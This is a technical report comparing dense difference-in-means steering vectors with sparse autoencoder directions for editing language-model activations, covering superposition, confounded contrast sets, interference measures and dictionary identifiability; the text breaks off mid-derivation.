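# Sparse dictionaries and dense directions as bases for interventions on neural networks

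## Two ways to edit a model's activations, and what would make an edit robust

Activation steering changes what a language model does by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. The experimenter has to choose a direction in which to push the activations, and there are two main ways to get one. The simpler is to collect text that has some property and text that lacks it, then subtract the model's average activations on the second set from those on the first. The alternative is a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions that a separate network learns from the model's activations before anyone has named a property. A dictionary takes far more work to produce than a subtraction, so the case for using one depends on its edits being better in some way, such as working on inputs nobody tried when building them or having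 fewer side effects.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, often thousands of numbers long, and that vector is the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers work largely by addition. In the simplified account that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives, a layer takes the vector $x$ that it receives for a token and adds two more vectors to it:

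$$x_{\text{next}} = x + a + m .$$

Here $a$ comes from the attention mechanism, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ comes from a small network called an MLP, which processes only this token's vector. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps in real models. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and most steering experiments edit it. Every component reads from this sum and adds to it, so a vector an experimenter adds at one layer reaches later layers by the same route as the model's own contributions.

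According to the linear representation hypothesis, as stated in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. A concept here is any property of the input or output that the network may represent, such as "written in French". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah breaks the hypothesis into two properties: features combine by addition, and a stronger presence of a feature corresponds to a longer vector along the same line. A familiar example from older work on word vectors is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Olah separates these properties from the further claim that every feature is one-dimensional, which he thinks matters less.

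If the one-dimensional version holds, an activation $x$ is a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, u_i ,$$

which is also the model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt. Here $u_i$ is the direction of true feature $i$, a variable that the network actually encodes, and $f_i$ is its value on this token. Raising $f_i$ by some amount $\alpha$ is then exactly the same thing as adding $\alpha u_i$ to the activation. That is the whole justification for steering. The trouble is that nobody knows the $u_i$, or even which concepts have one, so every method has to estimate them.

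### A direction from contrasting examples

The standard estimate is the difference in means. Average the activations on examples with the concept, average them on examples without it, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept absent}).$$

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each of their pairs contains the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at the letter, subtracted within each pair and averaged over the pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that this gives the same vector as subtracting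 the two groups' averages, so pairing matters only for the choice of data. Because both members of a pair share a question, whatever the question alone contributes to the activation should largely cancel. Any other consistent difference between the two groups stays in the vector. If the sycophantic answer were always "(A)", the vector would also contain the difference between the letters A and B.

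Steering then replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, using a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it. Panickssery and colleagues added $\alpha v$ at every token after the user's prompt. In one of their examples, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and $\alpha = 2$, the model calls this a great idea, but with $\alpha = -2$ it declines to recommend the diet.

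Papers differ in how they compute and apply $v$. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) averages over all the tokens of the answer. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses only the last token before the answer, and rescales $v$ to length one so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the push. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also rescales, adds the vector at layer 40 so that the second half of the network can still act on it, and includes a run with $\alpha = 0$ as a control. Because of these differences, a coefficient of 2 may be a much larger push in one paper than in another, and comparing methods at equal $\alpha$ can mean very little.

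In this report, a dense direction is any single vector computed for one concept without a sparse dictionary. The most common method is difference in means, but there are others, such as taking the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept.

### A direction from a sparse autoencoder

A dictionary is a set of vectors, called atoms, whose weighted sums reconstruct activations. The dictionaries here are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than the activation has dimensions, on the theory that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Nearly all the weights should be zero for any one activation, which makes the list of weights a sparse code.

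A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns the atoms together with a quick way of computing the code. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ atoms, the encoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

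In words: subtract a learned offset from the activation, take its inner product with each of the $n$ rows of the encoder matrix, add a bias to each result, and turn every negative number into zero (the job of the ReLU function). Each of the $n$ coordinates is a latent, and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_i ,$$

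where $w_i$, the $i$-th column of the decoder matrix, is the atom of latent $i$. So every latent comes with two vectors, an encoder row that determines when the latent is active and an atom that determines what it contributes. They need not point the same way.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

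The squared error favors rebuilding the activation accurately, and the L1 penalty on the code favors leaving latents at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without a further constraint, halving every $z_i$ and doubling the length of every atom would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its atom inside the penalty; others fix the atoms at length one. With either fix, the penalty still favors smaller values even when the right latents are active, so the code tends to understate how strongly a feature is present.

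Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with an activation function called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, leaving reconstruction error as the main training loss. This lets the experimenter directly set the average number of active latents per token, known as L0, which can only be controlled indirectly through $\lambda$ in the ReLU version. Later designs in the survey by Shi and colleagues keep the encoder and decoder but change the training objective or how latents are selected. BatchTopK fixes the average count over a batch so that some tokens can use more latents than others, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

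Sparse dictionaries grew quickly. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. By contrast, Panickssery and colleagues computed a steering vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

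The loss has no term for concepts or interventions. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited atoms, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly if its atoms densely filled the space, but it would reveal no structure. Low loss is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are the variables the network itself uses.

The two methods also differ in how they find a vector for a concept. With a dense direction, the experimenter starts from a concept, such as "written in French", and computes a vector for it. With a dictionary, the vectors already exist, and a person or an automated procedure has to search through thousands or millions of latents for one that is active on French text, usually by reading the passages where each latent has its highest values. A bad result from an SAE edit may therefore come from the dictionary or from the search.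 Shi and colleagues likewise argue that a steering score applies to a dictionary together with its selection procedure.

### Three edits with one latent

An experimenter can use a latent to intervene in three ways. The first is to add its atom to the activation, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha w_i$, as *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) does. This is the same operation as steering with a dense direction, except that the vector comes from a sparse dictionary. The second is to clamp the latent, forcing $z_i$ to a chosen value $c$ regardless of what the encoder computed. The third is to set the latent to zero, a clamp with $c = 0$ that is usually called ablation.

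All three move the activation along the same line, but by different amounts on different tokens. Suppose the atom has length one, and compare a token where the latent has the value 3 with a token where it is inactive:

| Edit | Shift along the atom | Latent at 3 | Latent at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the atom with $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha$ | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp the latent to 5 | $c - z_i$ | +2 | +5 |
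| Set the latent to zero | $-z_i$ | −3 | 0 |

Setting a latent to zero thus changes only the tokens on which the latent was active, whereas adding a fixed vector, dense or sparse, shifts the activations at every token equally. This selectivity seems to be a real advantage of having an encoder, but it depends on the encoder being accurate. If the latent fails to activate on some French sentences, zeroing it does nothing to those sentences, even if its atom represents French well.

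The table also assumes that the edit keeps the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes an activation as a weighted sum of atoms plus an error term $\varepsilon$. If an experimenter runs the activation through the SAE, changes one latent, and passes on the altered reconstruction, $\varepsilon$ is lost. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so passing on the reconstruction could discard up to 35% of it, even with no latent changed. Adding only the shift $(c - z_i)\,w_i$ to the original activation keeps $\varepsilon$.

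Ablation and addition are also tests of different things. Zhao explains that if setting a latent to zero removes a behaviour, the latent was necessary for it under the test conditions, and if adding the atom produces the behaviour, the direction was sufficient in that context. Both edits can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. Zhao advises testing them across many prompts and against controls.

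### Four demands on an edit

An edit can be robust in some senses but not others. Four properties cover most of what people want from a robust edit.

A robust edit should change the target behaviour on new inputs. The easier test uses new inputs from the same source as those used to build the edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this by splitting 100 items in half, building its vector on one half and steering on the other. The harder test involves a distribution shift, where the edit is used on inputs of a different kind from those used to build it. Panickssery and colleagues ran both tests, first on 50 held-out questions in the original multiple-choice format and then on free-form answers, which have no answer letter.

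An edit should also avoid collateral effects, which are changes to anything other than its target. Shi and colleagues distinguish a general loss of capability from changes in particular behaviours that the experimenter meant to preserve. These two kinds of effect need separate measurements. Panickssery and colleagues checked capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, but a model could keep its exam score while a "French" edit also made it more formal or more inclined to talk about food.

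The effect should hold over a range of strengths. An edit that works at $\alpha = 4$, does nothing at 3 and produces gibberish at 5 is of little use, since the right value will probably differ between prompts. Strength also complicates comparisons, because a stronger push usually increases both the target effect and the side effects. Two methods measured at one setting each may therefore look different even if their trade-offs are similar. Shi and colleagues ask for the target response across magnitudes for this reason.

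Finally, re-estimating the vector or the dictionary should give the same edit. The same examples always give the same difference in means, so testing its stability requires drawing new examples or rewording the prompts. SAE training also depends on a random initialization, so two runs on identical activations can produce different atoms. Seed stability is the degree to which the runs produce the same atoms. If a latent has no counterpart in the next run, its label and any tests of its side effects apply only to the original dictionary, and there is some reason to doubt that it was ever a variable of the network.

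An edit can pass this last test and still be wrong. New questions with the same flaw would produce the same vector contaminated by the letters A and B, and it would then fail on free-form text. Conversely, an edit based on a latent that appears in only one dictionary might still work well with that dictionary.

Many different sets of directions can reconstruct a model's activations equally well. The hypothesis in favour of dictionaries is that sparsity may identify the variables the network actually uses. If so, edits to those variables should carry over to new inputs and leave the rest of the computation mostly unchanged.

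Several kinds of evidence bear on the first of these claims. The geometry of overlapping features shows which features a dense direction can mix, and theorems state when a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to reordering and rescaling. Experiments with planted features check whether trained SAEs recover directions that the experimenter already knows, and retraining shows how much the learned dictionary depends on its random start. Evidence about edits to language models comes instead from steering benchmarks, which compare dense and sparse directions on the same targets, and from studies of side effects, some of which use random dictionaries as a control. The first claim could also hold without the second, since a dictionary might recover true features whose edits still have collateral effects because later layers combine those features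 in ways that no single atom describes.

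## How overlapping features turn a dense direction into a mixed edit

A layer that encodes more features than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so a push along one direction changes the values read along others. A vector computed from contrasting examples also picks up every feature that happened to be stronger on one side of the contrast. A sparse dictionary might avoid this mixing of co-occurring features, but it cannot remove the overlap between directions, which comes from how the network encodes features.

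### More features than dimensions

The usual model of superposition goes back to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks to pass many features through a narrow layer and rebuild them on the other side. Shi and colleagues write the activation as the same weighted sum of feature directions as before, now in matrix form:

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i .$$

The vector $f$ holds the values of $n$ features, nearly all of them zero on any one input. Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ and has $d < n$ entries. A dictionary that recovered the features perfectly would have these columns as its atoms.

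If the columns have length one, the simplest way to read feature B off an activation is to take the inner product with its direction:

$$\langle w_B, h\rangle = f_B + \sum_{i \neq B} f_i\, \langle w_B, w_i\rangle .$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_B$.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. They assign the features the directions $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. If at most one feature is active, applying a ReLU to $h$ recovers the first and applying it to $-h$ recovers the second. If each is active independently with probability $p$, both are active with probability $p^2$, so the scheme rarely fails when the features are rare. But when both features equal 1, the scheme recovers neither, because $h$ is zero, just as it is when neither is active.

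Steering can cause this failure. If an experimenter adds 1 to $h$ to switch the first feature on while the second is active, $h$ goes from $-1$ to 0. The second feature disappears, and the first still reads as absent. The experimenter used exactly the right direction, so knowing the true features does not guarantee a harmless edit.

With more dimensions the features have more room. The Welch bound gives the least overlap that any arrangement of $n$ unit-length directions in $d$ dimensions can achieve for its worst pair:

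$$\max_{i \neq j} \left|\langle w_i, w_j\rangle\right| \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions (the width of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B), this comes to about 0.019, or an angle of about 89 degrees. Real arrangements can be much less even. But if a network got close to this limit, 50 other features active at value 1 with random signs would disturb a readout by about 0.14, which a ReLU with a slightly negative bias could mostly filter out. The overlap is tolerable because few features are active at once. If all 16,383 others were active, they would disturb the readout by about 2.5 and swamp the signal.

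In the same even arrangement, steering along one feature's direction at strength 2 would move every other readout by only about 0.04. The overlap that superposition makes unavoidable is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect side effects, and dense directions have a bigger problem than this overlap.

### What a difference in means contains

Averaging is a linear operation, so the difference in means passes straight through $W$:

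$$v = W\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{present}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{absent}]\right) = \sum_i \Delta_i\, w_i .$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two sets in the average value of feature $i$. Every feature whose average differs contributes to the vector, weighted by $\Delta_i$. More examples shrink the accidental differences but not the systematic ones.

Say feature A is "written in French" and feature B is "about food", and their directions overlap by 0.1. The experimenter took most of the French text from recipe sites, so B averages 0.6 higher in the French set. A averages 1 higher, and everything else balances. The difference in means is then $v = w_A + 0.6\,w_B$. Adding it at strength 2 moves the readout along $w_B$ by $2 \times (0.6 + 0.1) = 1.4$:

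| Vector added at strength 2 | Shift in French readout | Shift in food readout |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, $w_A + 0.6\,w_B$ | 2.12 | 1.4 |
| Atom, $w_A$ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Difference in means with $w_B$ projected out, $w_A - 0.1\,w_B$ | 1.98 | 0 |

Only 0.2 of the 1.4 shift in food comes from overlap, and the atom also produces that part. The other 1.2 comes from the recipe sites. Reducing the strength doesn't help, because the difference in means moves food by 0.66 for every unit of French at any strength, compared with 0.1 for the atom.

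The last row comes from subtracting from $v$ its component along $w_B$. By this measure the cleaned-up dense vector is even better than the atom, because it also cancels the overlap. But if later layers respond to the features themselves rather than to these inner products, it has the drawback of lowering B by 0.2. This method also requires knowing $w_B$, so somebody must already have noticed the food problem.

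The food part of $v$ is hard to notice on the original kind of data. French pages on recipe sites really are more about food, so $v$ would look fine on held-out pages from the same sites. But in legal letters, where food is equally rare in both languages, using $v$ makes the model start to write about food. If $\Delta'_B$ is the difference in food between French and other text in the new setting, the gap between $v$ and the difference one would measure there is $(0.6 - \Delta'_B)\,w_B$. This is zero if the correlation carries over, $0.6\,w_B$ if it vanishes, and $1.2\,w_B$ if it reverses, so that French text is 0.6 *less* about food. The atom $w_A$ doesn't have this error, because it doesn't depend on which French text the experimenter collected.

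In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound of this kind. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from one group. From each set they computed a mean shift, subtracting the average over all concept classes instead of over a single contrast set. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2.

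Removing the component along the known topic direction raised the score back to 0.583. Xenos and colleagues also have a method that needs no topic labels. It measures how much the examples of each concept scatter around the overall mean, subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from that of the target, and keeps the leading directions of what remains. Projecting the mean shift onto those directions cut its cosine with the topic to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. A confound found only in the target's own examples would probably survive, because the method penalises only directions along which the other concepts' examples also scatter. Neither repair uses a sparse dictionary, which weakens the argument that removing confounds requires one.

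Vectors that nobody has deliberately contaminated are also mixtures. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took the difference in mean activations between answers to biomedical research questions and answers to general instructions. Depending on the prompt, the resulting vector pushed a model toward immune signalling, mouse models, disease or scientific studies in general. To separate these effects, they paired each biomedical activation with the most similar general one and trained a small SAE on the differences, using 16 latents with about four active at a time. They then had a language model name the concept that each steered answer had gained, and compared the names across 128 prompts. Average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference in means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separated vectors. Part of the gain came from a filter that discarded irrelevant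 or redundant vectors, since random example-level differences that passed the same filter also improved on the difference in means.

Their other dataset, which contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones, shows how parts of a mixture can cancel. In three of four combinations of model and layer, adding the "unsafe" vector left compliance with harmful requests at or below its unsteered level. The SAE found components in the vector for calling a request illegal or withholding details, plausibly because text about crime tends to activate those features too. Projecting one such component out of the vector raised the compliance score from 0.057 to 0.352 at the earlier layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The score rose by between 0.002 and 0.07 in the other three combinations, so cancellation explains one case well and the rest modestly at best.

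### Features that occur together in the network's own training

The overlap of 0.1 between French and food was an assumption. Related features could overlap far more than the Welch minimum, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained an autoencoder on Wikipedia passages whose true features are known. Each of 10,000 common words has its own feature, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the passage. Words that occur together often received positively overlapping directions, so an active "December" helps rebuild "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and related words formed clusters. The clusters were clearest in autoencoders with a narrow layer or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

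*Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a similar distinction between features that overlap because the network lacks room to separate them and features that overlap because of structure in the data. If the network encodes A and B along overlapping directions, a perfect dictionary will reproduce the overlap, and steering with the atom for "December" will also slightly shift "Christmas". Such overlap also depends on correlations in the training data, and Prieto and colleagues note that the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal on inputs with different correlations. A distribution shift can therefore spoil even an edit that uses a true feature direction, though by a different mechanism than in the case of the recipe sites.

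Overlapping features and a confounded contrast set can change a model's behavior in the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives the example that steering toward positive sentiment also makes models refuse fewer harmful requests, and attributes such effects to feature directions that are not orthogonal. The same effect would appear if the cheerful texts in the contrast set were also the more compliant ones.

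Whether an overlap matters also depends on how often the two features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this into a measure that they call effective interference. For two latents $i$ and $j$ of an SAE with unit-length atoms,

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the inner product of the atoms, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both latents are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their values on those inputs. Take two pairs of atoms that both overlap by 0.1, with an average product of 4. If one pair is active together on a tenth of tokens and the other on one token in ten thousand, their effective interference is 0.04 and 0.00004. A table of angles would rate them as equal.

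Costa and Tolooshams found that in SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. This was apparently because training mainly separated the atoms that are active together. When the encoder rows could differ from the atoms, atoms that were often active together tended to overlap positively, but the encoder row of one had an inner product near zero with the atom of the other.

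This affects how one should measure a side effect. In the French example, adding the atom $w_A$ shifts the inner product with $w_B$ by 0.2, but it would not change the inner product with an encoder row for food that is orthogonal to $w_A$. Neither measurement settles how the model's later layers would respond. Costa and Tolooshams state explicitly that effective interference describes how an SAE's reconstruction adds up, and that nothing about downstream behaviour follows from it.

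Another reason for caution in using effective interference to predict side effects is that the frequencies $\pi_{ij}$ come from ordinary text. Adding $w_A$ at every token makes A active alongside features that almost never occur with it otherwise, such as the opposite feature in the one-dimensional example. A pair can have negligible effective interference in normal use only because the two features never occur together, so they can still interfere when steering makes both active.

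### An atom is also a dense vector

The main objection is that an atom is also a dense vector, typically with nearly all of its few thousand entries nonzero, and steering with it still means adding a vector to the activation. Rewriting a given steering vector in terms of atoms doesn't help either. If $v = \sum_i c_i w_i$, then adding $\alpha v$ gives later layers the same activation as raising the coefficient of each atom $w_i$ by $\alpha c_i$.

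I think this objection is correct, and it limits how a dictionary could help. A dictionary might help the experimenter choose a better direction, allow an edit that depends on which latents are active, or allow an edit that changes only a few coefficients.

In principle, the recipe example supports using a dictionary to choose the direction, because a dictionary can supply $w_A$ even if no one suspects that food is a problem, whereas the projection in the table needs $w_B$. But the method of Xenos and colleagues gets much of the same benefit from labelled examples of other concepts. The SAE of Hiramatsu and colleagues also has only 16 latents in a space of thousands of dimensions, far fewer than superposition seems to call for. And a learned atom may not be $w_A$. Shi and colleagues describe a failure called hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into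 one. An atom close to $w_A + 0.6\,w_B$ would have the same defect as the difference in means, even though it would be labelled "French".

A sparse dictionary can help choose a dense steering direction, which might work better than any of the dictionary's atoms. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) uses the SAE to measure the effects of steering vectors rather than to supply the vectors. It fits a linear map from steering vectors to the changes they cause in the SAE's latents. It then builds a dense vector from the target latent's column of that map and subtracts a correction for changes that occur regardless of which vector is used.

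Unlike adding a fixed vector, zeroing a latent depends on the current code, so zeroing the food latent would leave a legal letter unchanged. Shi and colleagues report a case from image generation in which Cassano and colleagues tested published methods that erase a concept by multiplying SAE latents by a negative number. At typical settings, between 45% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, and up to 61% of images had visible artifacts. Using the latents only to detect the concept, then replacing the flagged patches, cut one method's artifact rate from 57% to 16%.

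That result favors conditional edits, but the condition doesn't have to come from a dictionary. One could just as well train a classifier on labelled activations and apply a dense vector only where the classifier fires. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 named concepts in which difference-in-means directions and trained classifiers detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. But the latents exist before anyone has thought of the concept, which is an advantage if the experimenter wants to protect many features at once or doesn't know what to look for.

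The argument from changing few coefficients seems to me the weakest of these. Adding one atom from a *random* dictionary also changes exactly one coefficient of a sum over that dictionary. The number of changed coefficients matters only if the coefficients correspond to variables that the network uses, and then the benefit comes from having the right directions. An early attempt to aim directly for few changes also did poorly. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* compared its vectors with the pseudoinverse of its linear map, the standard least-squares way to raise one latent and leave the rest alone. The pseudoinverse did worse on all nine steering goals, often by a lot. For making the model talk about London, it scored 0.07 against 0.54.

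Even counting the coefficients of an existing steering vector is difficult. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) reports that running such a vector through an SAE can give misleading results. In a difference in means, any feature that is stronger in the examples *without* the concept has a negative $\Delta_i$, but an SAE's code cannot contain negative numbers. For example, if the English half of the contrast set is more formal, $v$ includes a push away from formality that the encoder cannot represent. The encoder's biases are also learned from whole activations, while $v$ is a difference between activations. Fitting the coefficients by optimisation instead gives a better description of the vector but does not change its effect.

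### Different vectors with the same measured effect

If a dictionary is valuable because it finds the right direction, we need a way to tell which direction is right. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that we cannot tell by checking whether steering with a direction has the intended effect.

Their argument concerns small edits. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token, with respect to the activation. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J v$. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$, then

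$$J(v + v_0) = Jv ,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, as do infinitely many other combinations. Such vectors form the null space of $J$. The algebra is sound, but two vectors are equivalent on *every* prompt only if their difference lies in the null space for every prompt, and whether real models have a large shared null space is an empirical matter.

These measurements are weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the directions in which activations hardly vary over 200 prompts, and they acknowledge not verifying that it matches the null space of $J$. If they took one activation per prompt, as their notation suggests, 200 prompts could span at most 200 of the 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions they list for their two models. At least 90% of directions would then have appeared to be in the null space, regardless of how the model worked. A direction in which activations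 rarely vary may also have a large effect when someone changes the activations along it.

A behavioural test gives more direct evidence. For each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, the test used a difference in means $v$ computed from 50 pairs of prompts. Classifiers scored the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B when steered with $v$, and again when steered with $v$ plus a random unit-length vector orthogonal to it. The two sets of scores were compared using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and anything below 0.2 was treated as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

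They also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the difference in their effects, $d$, stayed below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and $d$ was only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider this their most striking case because the vectors point in nearly opposite directions, at an angle of about 123 degrees.

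A simpler explanation is that neither vector had much effect. If $v$ clearly made the text more positive, a vector pointing partly in the opposite direction should have tended to make the text more negative. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the same procedure could just as well have returned the opposite vector, with a cosine of +0.54. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot trait scores for strengths from 0 to 3. But every effect size they report compares two steered conditions. Without an effect size against *no* steering, a small difference between two vectors could mean that both work equally well or that both barely work.

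Their logit measurements show that the edits had an effect, but they don't support the null-space explanation, because adding a vector in the null space would not have moved the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. The other traits in Qwen look similar, and in Llama the added vector moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as $v$ did.

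They emphasise instead that adding the orthogonal vector moved the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of equal length, with a ratio of about 0.7 in Qwen. Geometry alone would give roughly this ratio. Adding an orthogonal vector of length $L$ moves the edit by $L$, while replacing $v$ with an unrelated vector of the same length moves it by about $\sqrt{2}\,L$, so the expected ratio is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The ratios for Llama range from 0.47 to 0.68, so geometry may not fully explain the results in that model.

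I think this is good evidence that trait classifiers are an imprecise way to compare steering vectors, but little evidence about how many directions are equivalent. The superposition model predicts the main result anyway. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically overlaps by about 0.016 with any given feature, so adding one to a steering vector should hardly change any one trait, even if it slightly changes many other things.

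The null-space argument still applies to atoms, since every step holds when $w_A$ replaces $v$. An experimenter who knew the true direction for French could add a random vector to it and see about the same amount of French. A score on the target behaviour therefore cannot show that an atom or a difference in means is a true feature. Looking at more of the output would rule out some false candidates, but not those that differ from the true feature only within a shared null space.

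An atom must also contribute to a sparse reconstruction of the activations, a constraint that doesn't come from behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering vectors need some structural constraint, and list sparsity among those they did not test. Whether sparsity is enough to determine the directions uniquely is a mathematical question that depends on assumptions about the data.

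## When sparse data determine a unique dictionary

Accurate reconstruction does not determine the atoms. Write each activation as $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the atoms and $z$ is the code. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, any invertible square matrix $M$ of the right size gives

$$x = Az = (AM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so $AM$ is a different dictionary that reconstructs every activation equally well.

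Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives, because $M^{-1}z$ usually has many more nonzero entries than $z$. Whether it excludes all of them depends on the data. In the earlier example of French and food features, we could replace the food atom with the sum of the French and food atoms. A French recipe would then need one atom instead of two, but an English recipe would need two (the mixture minus the French atom) instead of one. If French recipes outnumber English ones, the mixed dictionary gives sparser codes on average.

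Now suppose that no activation may use more than two atoms. An English text on food law has the features "food" and "law", but representing it with the mixed dictionary takes three atoms, so one such text rules out that dictionary. The classical uniqueness theorems generalise this argument by limiting the number of active atoms to $k$ and assuming that the features occur in enough different combinations.

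A more basic problem is that an activation may have several sparse codes even in the correct dictionary, and then we can't tell which features are active.

### When an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose that $A$ is known and that two different codes, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, give the same activation. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $A$ maps it to zero. Some set of at most $2k$ atoms must therefore be linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero.

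The size of the smallest dependent set is the *spark* of the dictionary. Codes with at most $k$ active atoms are therefore unique if

$$\text{spark}(A) > 2k,$$

a condition that goes back to Donoho and Elad (2003). It is also necessary. If $2k$ atoms are dependent, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for one activation.

The spark is at most $d+1$, because any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the maximum spark of 2,305 would allow up to 1,152 active atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition when $d \ge 2k$. But computing the spark of a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The condition also rules out only codes that give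 exactly the same activation. Two very different codes might still give almost the same activation, and a little noise would then make them indistinguishable.

One might hope that atoms pointing in well-separated directions would avoid collisions. A small example from Shi and colleagues shows otherwise. Put three unit vectors in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. No three directions in a plane overlap less in the worst case (they reach the Welch bound), and yet

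$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0 .$$

An activation with all three features equally active is identical to one with none active, so no decoder can distinguish them. Because the spark here is 3, codes are unique only if at most one feature is active at a time.

Good separation does help if there is enough of it. The coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. Suppose that $s$ atoms are dependent, with weights $v_i$ that make the sum zero, and let $v_j$ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with $a_j$ gives

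$$|v_j| \le \mu \sum_{i \ne j} |v_i| \le \mu\,(s-1)\,|v_j| ,$$

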